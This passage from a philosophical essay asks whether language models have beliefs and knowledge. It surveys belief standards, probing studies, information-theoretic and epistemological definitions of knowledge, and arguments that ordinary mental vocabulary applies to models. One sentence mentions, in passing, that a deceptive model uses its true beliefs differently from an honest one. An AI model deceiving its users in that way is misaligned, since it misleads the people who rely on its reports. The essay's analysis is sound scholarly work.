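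### Four standards for a belief-like state

Many states could pass Harding's tests without being beliefs, including a state that marks a noun as plural. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) look for a more specific kind of state, one that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Such a mark can be wrong, so they see no need for a separate condition about misrepresentation. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

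Accuracy requires that the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, the states we call beliefs should be true fairly often. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing the marks with the known answers. If the marks are degrees of belief, they can use a penalty such as the Brier score, which is (1 − *x*)² for a degree of belief *x* in a truth and *x*² for the same degree in a falsehood. For a truth, a degree of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01, while a degree of 0.6 gets 0.16. Someone whose real degree of belief is *c* expects the penalty *c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*², which is smallest when *x* = *c*, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty.

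Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief, since a probe can do well on a list of facts and then fail once researchers add sentences containing "not".

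Coherence requires the marks to fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. The same method of reading the marks should work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". One reason for requiring coherence comes from Davidson and Lewis, who thought that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs unless those beliefs largely cohere. Another is that a measurement shouldn't depend on superficial wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, they can check whether a model treats the number of stars in the Milky Way as either even or odd without knowing which it is. The test must look at the internal marks, since what a model says about its confidence may not match them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*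 discusses work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models' reported degrees of belief break basic rules of probability, which counts against the reports but doesn't settle whether the marks are coherent.

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the marks work across subjects. If a probe trained on sentences about cities also works for plants and arithmetic, researchers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. To measure uniformity, they train a probe on some subjects and test it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time, though a more sophisticated probe than one that looks for a single direction in the activity might find a common pattern.

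The use standard requires the model to rely on the marks in a way that suits belief, because beliefs are commonly thought to guide action. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It first recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark. Yetman would make this standard more precise by requiring the state to play a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour, and the behaviour to survive small changes in circumstances.

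### A worked stipulation

We can combine these parts into an explicit definition. An instance *M* **believes** *p* if and only if it has a set of internal states, and there is a single rule *d* that reads a number from 0 to 1 off the state for each sentence, such that:

1. on settled questions that *M*'s training covered well, *d* usually gives high numbers to truths and low numbers to falsehoods;
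2. the numbers for paraphrases agree, and the numbers for negations and simple combinations roughly obey the rules of probability;
3. *d* also works on subjects that researchers didn't use to find it;
4. changing the state for a sentence, and as little else as possible, changes what *M* writes to fit the new number, in several kinds of task;
5. *d* gives *p* a number above 0.9.

The reference to several kinds of task in clause 4 helps exclude relays. Ward (2026) similarly counts states that direct behaviour as representations only if they can be separated from any particular behaviour.

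Clauses 1 to 4 concern the whole set of states, and only clause 5 mentions *p*, which makes false belief possible. Suppose *d* gives 0.95 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Clause 1 allows occasional failures, so the instance has a false belief about Australia. If clause 1 required the right number for every sentence, Dretske's problem would return.

Suppose that *d* gives 0.97 to "Paris is the capital of France", 0.96 to "France's capital is Paris" and 0.04 to "Paris is not the capital of France". The numbers for the first sentence and its negation add up to 1.01, which is close enough to 1. Suppose also that when researchers lower the number for Paris being the capital, the instance stops sending travellers to Paris to see the French capital and stops saying that the Louvre is in the capital. If the states also do well on other subjects, the instance believes that Paris is the capital.

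The definition also helps with the instance whose context opens with the novel about Bordeaux. If the number for Paris stayed at 0.95 while the instance wrote "Bordeaux", that would suggest the instance was going along with the story and hadn't changed its view. Researchers would first have to check that the number was about the real France and not the France of the novel.

A state that a probe can read but the model never uses doesn't meet the definition. A probe for Paris could recover the words of the prompt and add geography it learned in its own training, just as a probe could have worked out the Othello board from a record of the moves. The activity it reads might satisfy clauses 1, 2, 3 and 5, but editing that activity wouldn't change the model's travel advice to match, so clause 4 would exclude it. Simple probes, which Harding prefers, make this less likely because they have little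 room to learn geography.

The definition has more difficulty with a state that represents what someone else believes. In a story where the narrator says that a shop is closed but Anna thinks it is open, a state that tracks Anna's opinion will be wrong. Clause 1 can exclude this state once researchers include enough of her mistakes in their tests. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" matches truth on most of the settled facts that researchers can use as tests. A state that tracks this property could be accurate, fairly coherent and much the same across subjects. A model might well use it too, because pretraining rewards writing what people would write. Such a state could therefore satisfy all five clauses.

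Researchers could look for a difference on popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If editing the relevant state changes the model's prediction about a survey of public opinion, but not its advice to an astronaut who wants to photograph the wall, the state probably represents opinion. Clause 4 should therefore require changes in the model's behavior on tasks whose success depends on *p* itself, not only on what people think about *p*. This requirement will be hard to apply in general. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that there is no comprehensive test of use, because nobody knows the overall procedure that determines what a model writes. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but it uses them quite differently from an honest one.

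### Which clauses belong to the ordinary concept

Clause 4 comes closest to the ordinary concept, since we expect people's beliefs to affect what they do. Clause 2 partly matches it. We tolerate some inconsistency in people, but someone who randomly asserted and denied that Paris was in France would hardly have a belief about it. Clause 1 has a precedent in Davidson's principle that an interpreter must start by treating a stranger as mostly right about obvious things, but requiring accuracy instead of reasonableness is a choice made for research purposes.

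Clause 3 is also a choice. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation at all. If neuroscientists discovered that a woman's brain stored her beliefs about cities and her beliefs about plants in different ways, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about one of them. Similarly, a model that fails clause 3 is harder to study, but it may still have beliefs in the ordinary sense. The threshold of 0.9 is also a convention.

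The decision to look inside models was partly practical. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that economists' usual methods of measuring belief don't work on models, because a model can't receive the winnings from a bet and may not care about money. They also thought that models' behaviour gave little evidence, because models did no long-term planning. The second reason has weakened now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but researchers can still inspect and edit a model's activity far more easily than a person's.

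Researchers with a different purpose may define belief very differently. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input and guides the model's answer, whether or not the model holds anything to be true. A model that is told the capital of France is New York and then asked for the capital can have competing "beliefs" for Paris and New York. The researchers measured how often they could decode each answer from the activity across layers and positions, and subtracted the false answer's share from the true answer's. Over many such questions, the median difference in Gemma-3 27B fell from 0.45 with no false suggestion to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer, and in Llama-3 70B it fell from 0.61 to 0.21.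 Amplifying a chosen answer steered the models' final answers with success rates between 66.7% and 85.4%.

These results are good evidence of use, but the definition omits much of what distinguishes belief from other attitudes. "New York" might be active because the model is about to reject it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole response to reduce this problem, but a concept can remain active throughout a long rejection. Under the five-clause stipulation, the model would believe that New York was the capital only if *d* gave that sentence a high number. Two laboratories using these two definitions could therefore both report "beliefs" in the same model while describing different states.

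### Must a belief aim at truth?

None of the five clauses requires a model's states to be *supposed* to be true. Hofweber and colleagues think belief does require this. In their view, truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. They argue that the states of a model with only pretraining are instead supposed to help predict text, and a false picture of the world that predicted the training text well would meet that standard. Even an accurate internal model of the world wouldn't consist of beliefs, because its accuracy would matter only as a means to prediction.

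Later training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its states may acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that connecting a model to a camera, or pretraining it on text selected for its truth, could have the same effect. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to identify a function involving the world in pretraining, and looks for one in later training on outputs that people have labelled as true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models generally lack beliefs after pretraining alone but may have them after the right further training.

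Their argument about pretraining may prove too much. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, evolution selects for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth as a by-product. If a state's standard of correctness depended only on the final goal of the process that produced it, the correctness of human beliefs would depend on whether they helped people reproduce. A defender of truth as a norm can reply that a part may have its own function that serves a larger one. For example, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped animals reproduce. But a state in a pretrained model could likewise have the function of tracking truth, if it helps the model predict text by doing so.

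Human feedback raises the opposite worry. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it may connect a model to what the raters believe rather than to the truth. If raters accept a popular misconception, they will reward the model for repeating it. The training that was supposed to turn states into beliefs could then produce states that track other people's opinions, and clause 4 has trouble excluding such states. Training on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to run, connects a model more closely to the truth, but only for some subjects.

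The norm also affects whether incoherence counts as a fault. Hofweber and colleagues compare a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply, with a person who violates them by holding contradictory beliefs. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that is only supposed to predict it has no obligation to be coherent. A model trained for truthfulness does have that obligation, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Clause 2 doesn't depend on this argument, because it concerns how coherent a model's states are, which a researcher can measure without deciding whether incoherence would be a fault.

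One could add a sixth clause, requiring the states to have the function of being true. Two models could have identical weights even though engineers trained one on text they had selected for its truth and the other on the same text without caring whether it was true. Hofweber and colleagues hold that selecting true text by design can matter where merely happening to use it doesn't, so perhaps only the first model would have beliefs. But both models would give the same answers to every prompt, and any edit would affect both in the same way, so the sixth clause wouldn't help anyone predict or correct either model. Someone who asks whether a model can be *mistaken* in the sense that a person can may still want to include it.

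## Defining knowledge for a model

A model can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it can't know this, because the capital is Canberra. Knowledge implies truth, so a definition of knowledge can't refer only to what goes on inside the model. If France moved its capital to Bordeaux tonight, a model's weights would be the same tomorrow and it would still believe that Paris was the capital, but it would no longer know what the capital was.

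Knowledge requires more than true belief. Suppose a forger invents a biography of a minor composer, makes up her year of birth and happens to get it right. A model trained on the forgery may give the correct year and meet every condition for believing it, but only by luck. The further condition, such as good evidence or a reliable connection to the fact, is meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck.

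These extra conditions make the word useful. If a colleague tells us that Maria knows when the train leaves, we infer that the time she has in mind is right, that we can safely act on it, and that she will tell us if we ask. One way to test a definition of "knowledge" for models is to check which of these inferences still hold when we say that a model knows something.

### Belief caused by information

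Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises a theory from his 1981 book that deals with truth and luck together. It rests on his strict definition of information. In symbols, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

*P*(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and *P*(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. As Jaeger (2004) explains, this makes the information in a signal relative to a given subject. Knowledge is then belief that such information causes or sustains.

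Suppose a friend has promised to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have been knocking, you don't know it even if your friend is at the door, because the mere fact that someone knocked doesn't carry the information that your friend has arrived.

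Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that gave two independent claims a probability of 0.91 each would carry the information that each is true, but not that both are, since the probability of both would be only 0.83. Copying causes a similar loss. A fact may reach a model through a witness, a reporter, an encyclopedia, a web page and the training process. If each of these five links is 95% reliable and an error at any of them spoils the message, the whole chain is only 77% reliable. Finally, someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has excellent reason to think it will lose, but doesn't know this before the draw.

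A model trained on partly false text seems to fail this standard almost everywhere. If 5% of the sentences it treats as true are false, then the fact that it treats a sentence as true doesn't carry the information that the sentence is true. Dretske partly answers this with the example of a voltmeter, whose spring could break, but while the instrument is sound we treat the spring as fixed and set the probability of such failures to zero. He also allows that a gullible man, who would believe anyone who told him there were elephants in the yard, knows they are there when he sees them, so a poor general record doesn't rule out knowledge of a particular fact.

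We could apply the definition one fact at a time. Models tend to absorb what their training text repeats. For the French capital, repetition is a good sign of truth, because if the capital were Lyon, the same pages would say Lyon. But people also repeat misconceptions, such as the one about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon. On subjects like that, repetition isn't a reliable sign of truth, so a model that picked up a truth through repetition wouldn't know it. Where to draw the line between the two kinds of subject is partly a practical decision, as Dretske concedes about the conditions we treat as fixed. He also limited his analysis to perceptual knowledge, so applying it to a system that learns from text extends it.

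In *Probability and information*, Suppes considers the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, but not one that ruins the general plan. Lowering the requirement to 0.95 would let many more of a model's states qualify. But one "known" sentence in twenty could then be false, so we could no longer infer *p* from "it knows *p*". Requiring that *p* also be true would restore the inference, but then anyone who was going to lose a lottery would know it before the draw, because the probability of losing is above 0.95.

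### Definitions from epistemology

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, review standard definitions of knowledge from epistemology and formalise versions for language models. They cover five views, and a model must meet different conditions under each to count as knowing something.

| Knowledge is | To know that Paris is the capital of France, a model needs | Can a user rely on it? |
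|---|---|---|
| true belief | the belief, together with beliefs that follow from it, such as that France has a capital | Not always, because a lucky belief could qualify. |
| justified true belief | the belief and good grounds for it, such as a source or an argument | Yes, if the grounds produced the answer and the model didn't make them up afterwards. |
| a basic mental state, with no belief as an ingredient | a kind of state that it can be in only towards facts | Yes, but inspecting the model alone can't show that it is in such a state. |
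| true belief that comes from intellectual virtue | the belief, reached through something like carefulness or concern for the truth | Yes, where the same virtue is at work. |
| what makes for correct predictions | success on questions whose answers depend on the fact | Only for questions like the ones it gets right. |

On the first four views, if a model knows *p*, then *p* is true. This could fail on the last view if prediction were the only test, because a false assumption can still give accurate predictions. For example, a builder who treats the Earth as flat can lay out a whole village without a mistake.

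Fierro and colleagues argue that research on language models uses "knowledge" in ways that are inconsistent with these definitions or leave gaps. They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they prefer and whether models can really know things. The answers matter for a descriptive definition because they are evidence of how the two professions use the word. But they can't show which stipulation would be most useful, just as an opinion poll couldn't settle Turing's question about whether machines can think.

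In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) starts from the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, the kind people have of grammatical rules they can't state. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when one internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule covers. Davies denied that neural networks could acquire such knowledge, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture meet his conditions. The account explains behaviour well but largely leaves out truth. If a common cause were enough for knowledge, the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome could "know" that the tower was there, so this notion of knowledge is closer to belief.

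### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Most people know that it's easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, think people grasp this by using a world model, a mental representation that preserves the causal structure of things, such as how objects move when pushed. They call the resulting knowledge worldly knowledge. They are willing to grant language models instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of what it can do.

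Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 the question about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. Anyone who pictured the objects would see that the two questions are the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works best for common phrases. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the example is more useful for explaining the distinction than for judging current models.

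Someone who hears that a model has instrumental knowledge of *p* can still infer that *p* is true, because the definition covers only true propositions. But they can't infer that the model will get *p* right when it is worded differently, as they could with a person who understood how balls and boxes behave. The difference is one of degree. World models take a lot of computation to run, and Yildirim and Paul expect training to produce only as much of one as common tasks need. For example, a rough simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but tracing its path takes a finer one. A model could therefore predict the direction reliably but not the path.

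### Knowledge as ranking

Researchers who want to measure knowledge need a definition they can compute. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that the field hasn't agreed on one, and judges models by their output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted a definition that would also apply to information a model never expresses. They take a question with a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, give each answer a score, and calculate

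*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5, and a *K* of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external one.

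They tested three open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another model to judge which were correct, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The internal score, which came from a linear probe, beat every external score for every model and type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

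One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of writing them ordered only three pairs correctly, because "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" had 0.012. Ranking them by asking Gemma whether each was true ordered five correctly. The probe ordered all eight correctly, even though Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, on average, the probe ranked the answers perfectly although the model never wrote a correct one and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

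Knowledge like this clearly doesn't imply that the model will tell us the answer if we ask, and it may not imply belief either. The probe's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. If we read these numbers as degrees of belief, Gemma had perfect knowledge of something it didn't believe. This is possible because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and an answer with a low score can still rank above answers with lower ones. The information also doesn't have to guide anything the model writes, so some hidden knowledge may be more like the tracks in the snow.

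The definition averages *K* over every wording of a question, but the study used one wording per question to save computation. It also left out whether a model knows related facts, such as whether a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France.

Later work found a simpler explanation for some apparent cases of hidden knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model answered "yes" even to invalid conclusions because its scores were strongly biased towards that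 answer. Correcting the bias by a single fixed amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

That can't be the whole explanation of the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, ten visible features of the text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. A probe's success may therefore be partly due to such features. Their own definition of knowledge is very permissive, since it says a model knows whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear probe can predict its validity from the model's internal state, even if the model doesn't use that information.

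### Storing a fact and being able to recall it

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a team that includes Gekhman, went back to defining knowledge by output alone. Let *g*(*q*) be the share of a model's gradable answers to *q* that are correct. Then a model

- *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for **at least one** task that closely recreates the passage where the fact appeared;
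- *knows* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for **every** question in a varied set.

One example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, the researchers might give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the club's name. To test knowledge, they ask the model where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, with two wordings of each question.

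GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but didn't know directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning helps with factual questions mainly by aiding recall and much less by breaking questions into steps. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be encoded facts that the right prompt would bring out.

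This definition of knowledge is stricter than ordinary usage in that recognising an answer without recalling it doesn't count. If a woman can't think of a band's name but recognises it as soon as someone says it, we would normally say she knew it all along. The definition is also looser, because the models answered each question eight times and a model could count as knowing a fact even if three of those answers were wrong, an error rate few people would accept from a colleague they relied on.

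### Relying on an answer nobody has checked

Both teams compare a model's answers with the correct ones before they credit it with knowledge. The inference "it knows *p*, so *p* is true" is valid on their definitions, but nobody can use it to find out whether *p* is true, because they need the answer before they can say that the model knows *p*. By contrast, we learn from Maria's job or past record that she knows the timetable, and then we learn the time of the train from her.

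To tell whether a model knows an answer, a user needs a sign that can be read without having the answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's state after the question and before the model has written anything. The probe scored a question the model could answer higher than one it got wrong in all eight attempts 95.3% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 92.3% for Gemma-4-12B and 89.0% for Gemma-4-31B. Question length and the popularity of the subject were little better than chance at telling the two kinds of question apart, so the probe wasn't just picking out short questions or famous people.

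A warning like this would give users a reason to rely on some answers and check others. But the test left out facts that a model gets right only some of the time, which are the facts where users most need a warning. The probe also did worst on the largest of the three models. Anyone who trusts it on a new subject assumes that the state it reads also correlates with correct answers there.

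## The view that the ordinary words already apply

A traveller asks a model for the capital of Mongolia, gets "Ulaanbaatar", and tells a friend that the model knew the answer. Some philosophers think this remark is true in the ordinary sense of "knew". If they are right, nobody has to stipulate a new meaning, and the changing-the-subject objection doesn't arise. But they have to show that models meet the ordinary standard for knowing something.

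### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest case in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They first point out that any user can see ChatGPT understand and answer questions, make suggestions, and correct itself when told it has named the wrong author of a book. They then argue that some mental features imply others. On their view, anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Anyone who grants that a model answers questions therefore has reason to grant it knowledge, beliefs and goals.

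Cappelen and Dever think we should investigate whether models have beliefs before settling on a theory of belief, whereas most philosophers would begin with the theory and check whether models fit it. Biologists found and studied frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, we find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the grammar.

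Cappelen and Dever offer the links as evidence of a mind, in the way that finding Jones over a corpse with a knife is evidence that Jones is the murderer. They don't claim that having a mind consists in answering questions. Philosophers have imagined systems that behave like people but have no minds. Those examples are a problem for anyone who defines the mind by behaviour, but against Cappelen and Dever they show only that the evidence could mislead, as any evidence can.

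How good the evidence is depends partly on how good people are at recognising minds. Cappelen and Dever put our accuracy well above 99%. We don't mistake refrigerators for believers, and even ELIZA didn't fool people for long. But people earned this record with other people, animals and household objects, not with systems trained on human writing. Suppose the usual signs of belief appear in 99% of things with beliefs and 1% of things without. Starting from even odds, seeing the signs raises the probability of belief to 0.99. If training on human text would produce the same signs in 90% of systems without beliefs, the probability rises only to

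0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

The 90% is invented, but some such figure matters more to the argument than our success with refrigerators.

Cappelen and Dever argue that users mean what they say about models literally, because speakers usually withdraw a figure of speech when challenged. A man who says his refrigerator is angry with him will admit that refrigerators don't get angry. If he says that ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and someone asks whether ChatGPT can really tell people things, he will say yes and describe the directions. This is good evidence that he means it literally. But a driver will also insist that her satnav told her to turn left, and she needn't think that it believes anything, so "tell" may have a literal use that doesn't imply belief.

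Much of the argument depends on the step from answering to knowing. Cappelen and Dever say that if Claude answers "Madrid" without knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain, its correct answer looks like a fluke, and we have no reason to rely on it for other capitals. This inference seems hasty, because an internal state that carries the information and guides the output would explain the answer, and people can accept this explanation while disagreeing about whether to call the state knowledge. Cappelen and Dever could fairly ask what else we require when we say that a person knows a capital.

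### What justifies a model's answer

Critics often object that models lack something belief or knowledge requires, a move Cappelen and Dever call the Game of Lacks. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reply that people can believe or know things without the missing feature, and sometimes that models have it in an unfamiliar form. They also argue that since models believe or know things, they must have whatever belief or knowledge requires. Similarly, if detectives have Smith's signed confession and learn that the murderer must have owned a gun, they should conclude that Smith owned one. But if their only evidence is that Smith owed the victim money, and a careful search turns up no gun, they should start to doubt his guilt. So this last reply works only when the evidence for the mental state is stronger than the evidence that the feature is missing.

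Justification is one such ingredient. A critic may say that a model has no senses and therefore no evidence, so its beliefs are unjustified and can't be knowledge. Cappelen and Dever point out that models can often give good reasons for their answers. When asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, ChatGPT cites the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the later groups it inspired. It is harder to say what evidence it has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Training on text that states this fact isn't the same as being told it, because a network at the start of training doesn't understand English. Trained models also reject some claims in their training text and know things that the text didn't include.

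Cappelen and Dever themselves suggest that the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is its evidence. They compare this with our sense of grammar. "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" immediately strikes an English speaker as ungrammatical, though few speakers could state the rule it breaks. That feeling comes from long exposure to English, in a brain suited to learning from it, and we count it as evidence. A model's inclinations also come from long exposure to language, so perhaps they are evidence for the model. Cappelen and Dever allow that the differences between the two kinds of training might matter.

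One difference that does seem to matter is that the way people use English largely determines what is grammatical in it, so a faculty trained on usage is bound to track grammar fairly well. But usage doesn't determine which city is the capital of Mongolia, and a model can be inclined toward the wrong answer on subjects with popular misconceptions. The comparison with grammar therefore doesn't show that models' answers are justified in general.

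### Contact with the world

Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about our shared world only if it can update them on evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever first reply that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet still have beliefs. This doesn't fully answer Shanahan, because even a dogmatist who never changes his political views will update his beliefs about the weather when he sees that it has started to rain.

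Cappelen and Dever also argue that models do update on new information. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT put the probability that the marble was red at 99.9%, and lowered it to 0% when they added that the marble was small. They argue that the model learned something about the world, even though it only received more text, because being told something is a way of learning. Text connects a model to marbles much as light and the eyes connect a person to them.

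The critic can add that a person who doubts what she sees can touch the object or ask someone else, while a model has only testimony. Cappelen and Dever reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that having several kinds of evidence wouldn't satisfy someone who doubted all of them. Their reply seems right, and many models now also take in images or control robots. The marble example is less convincing as evidence of belief. ChatGPT would have given the same numbers if the user had introduced the bag as part of a puzzle, and a person working through a puzzle supposes there is a bag without believing it. To show belief, the new information would have to affect what the model does outside the exercise.

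Goldstein and Levinstein give another reason not to demand direct contact. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other. A fall in air pressure causes both. A theory of representation must therefore allow indirect causal connections, and the route from cats to people to text to a model may be one of them.

### Starting from theories of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein take the approach that Cappelen and Dever reject. They collect the conditions that existing theories place on representation and belief and check whether models meet them. The Othello experiments provide evidence that a model meets two of these conditions: its states carry information, and they affect its behaviour.

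Some theories also require a system to use its representations in something like ordinary reasoning. In one experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the kind of sum we do on a clock face. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, getting all of them right but doing poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method that placed the numbers on a circle, and it did well on new sums too.

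According to structural theories, representations must be related to one another in the same way as the things they represent. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of zeros containing a single 1, and asked for the 1's direction. After seeing examples of only north and east, it could also identify south and west. It could also adapt when the researchers rotated the grids so that the right answers no longer matched the usual directions. GPT-3 seems to have learned how the directions relate to one another, not only separate facts about each.

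On other theories, a state represents something only if a process like natural selection gave it the function of representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies, because it keeps changes that reduce error. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments aren't. They conclude that there is strong evidence that models represent the world, despite failures such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that B is A.

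They are more cautious about belief. On most theories, a believer must also be disposed to act. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if *p* and your other beliefs were true. Producing text can count as acting, since someone who interacted with the world only through written messages could still have beliefs. Programs that use a language model to write software provide better evidence, because they divide a job into parts, write and test the code, and change the plan when it fails.

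Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for doubt. Users set a model's goals, and a session usually starts without memory of earlier ones. Neither point seems strong, since employees take their goals from managers and people with amnesia still have beliefs. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. Treating each session as a separate believer, much as Chalmers does for quasi-beliefs, deals only with changes between sessions. Another possible answer is that a model has one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This could explain away any inconsistency, so it needs evidence from inside the model, such as a state that stays the same while the answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

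### New names for new things

Some writers compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald show that this comparison can explain more than copied text. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because someone wrote the original. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning like this if the model takes the words from meaningful text and how it combines them depends on that text making sense.

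New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and state some facts about that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had used it for him before. A model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before.

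On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If models have intentions, there is no puzzle about how they can introduce names. If they don't, the intention might be the user's. But if a random process produced the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Perhaps readers supply the meaning. But then, if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only before wet nights, the croak would be an English word, since people could learn about the weather from it.

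Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they have some sympathy for the view that the names don't refer to anything. The standard theory may also be wrong that introducing a name requires intentions, since philosophers developed it when only people introduced names. The example is therefore only modest evidence that models have beliefs.

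### Arguments that explain the appearance away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends ordinary talk about models against two kinds of debunking argument. In one, critics argue from uneven performance. If a model succeeds at a task but fails at a slightly altered version, they infer that it never had the ability its success suggested. Similarly, a teacher should suspect memorised answers if a student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests.

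Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the inference is sound only if a lack of ability best explains the failure. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". In that case it is more like someone who can't see the letters than someone who can't count. People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the relevant ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, though they know that the Ark was Noah's.

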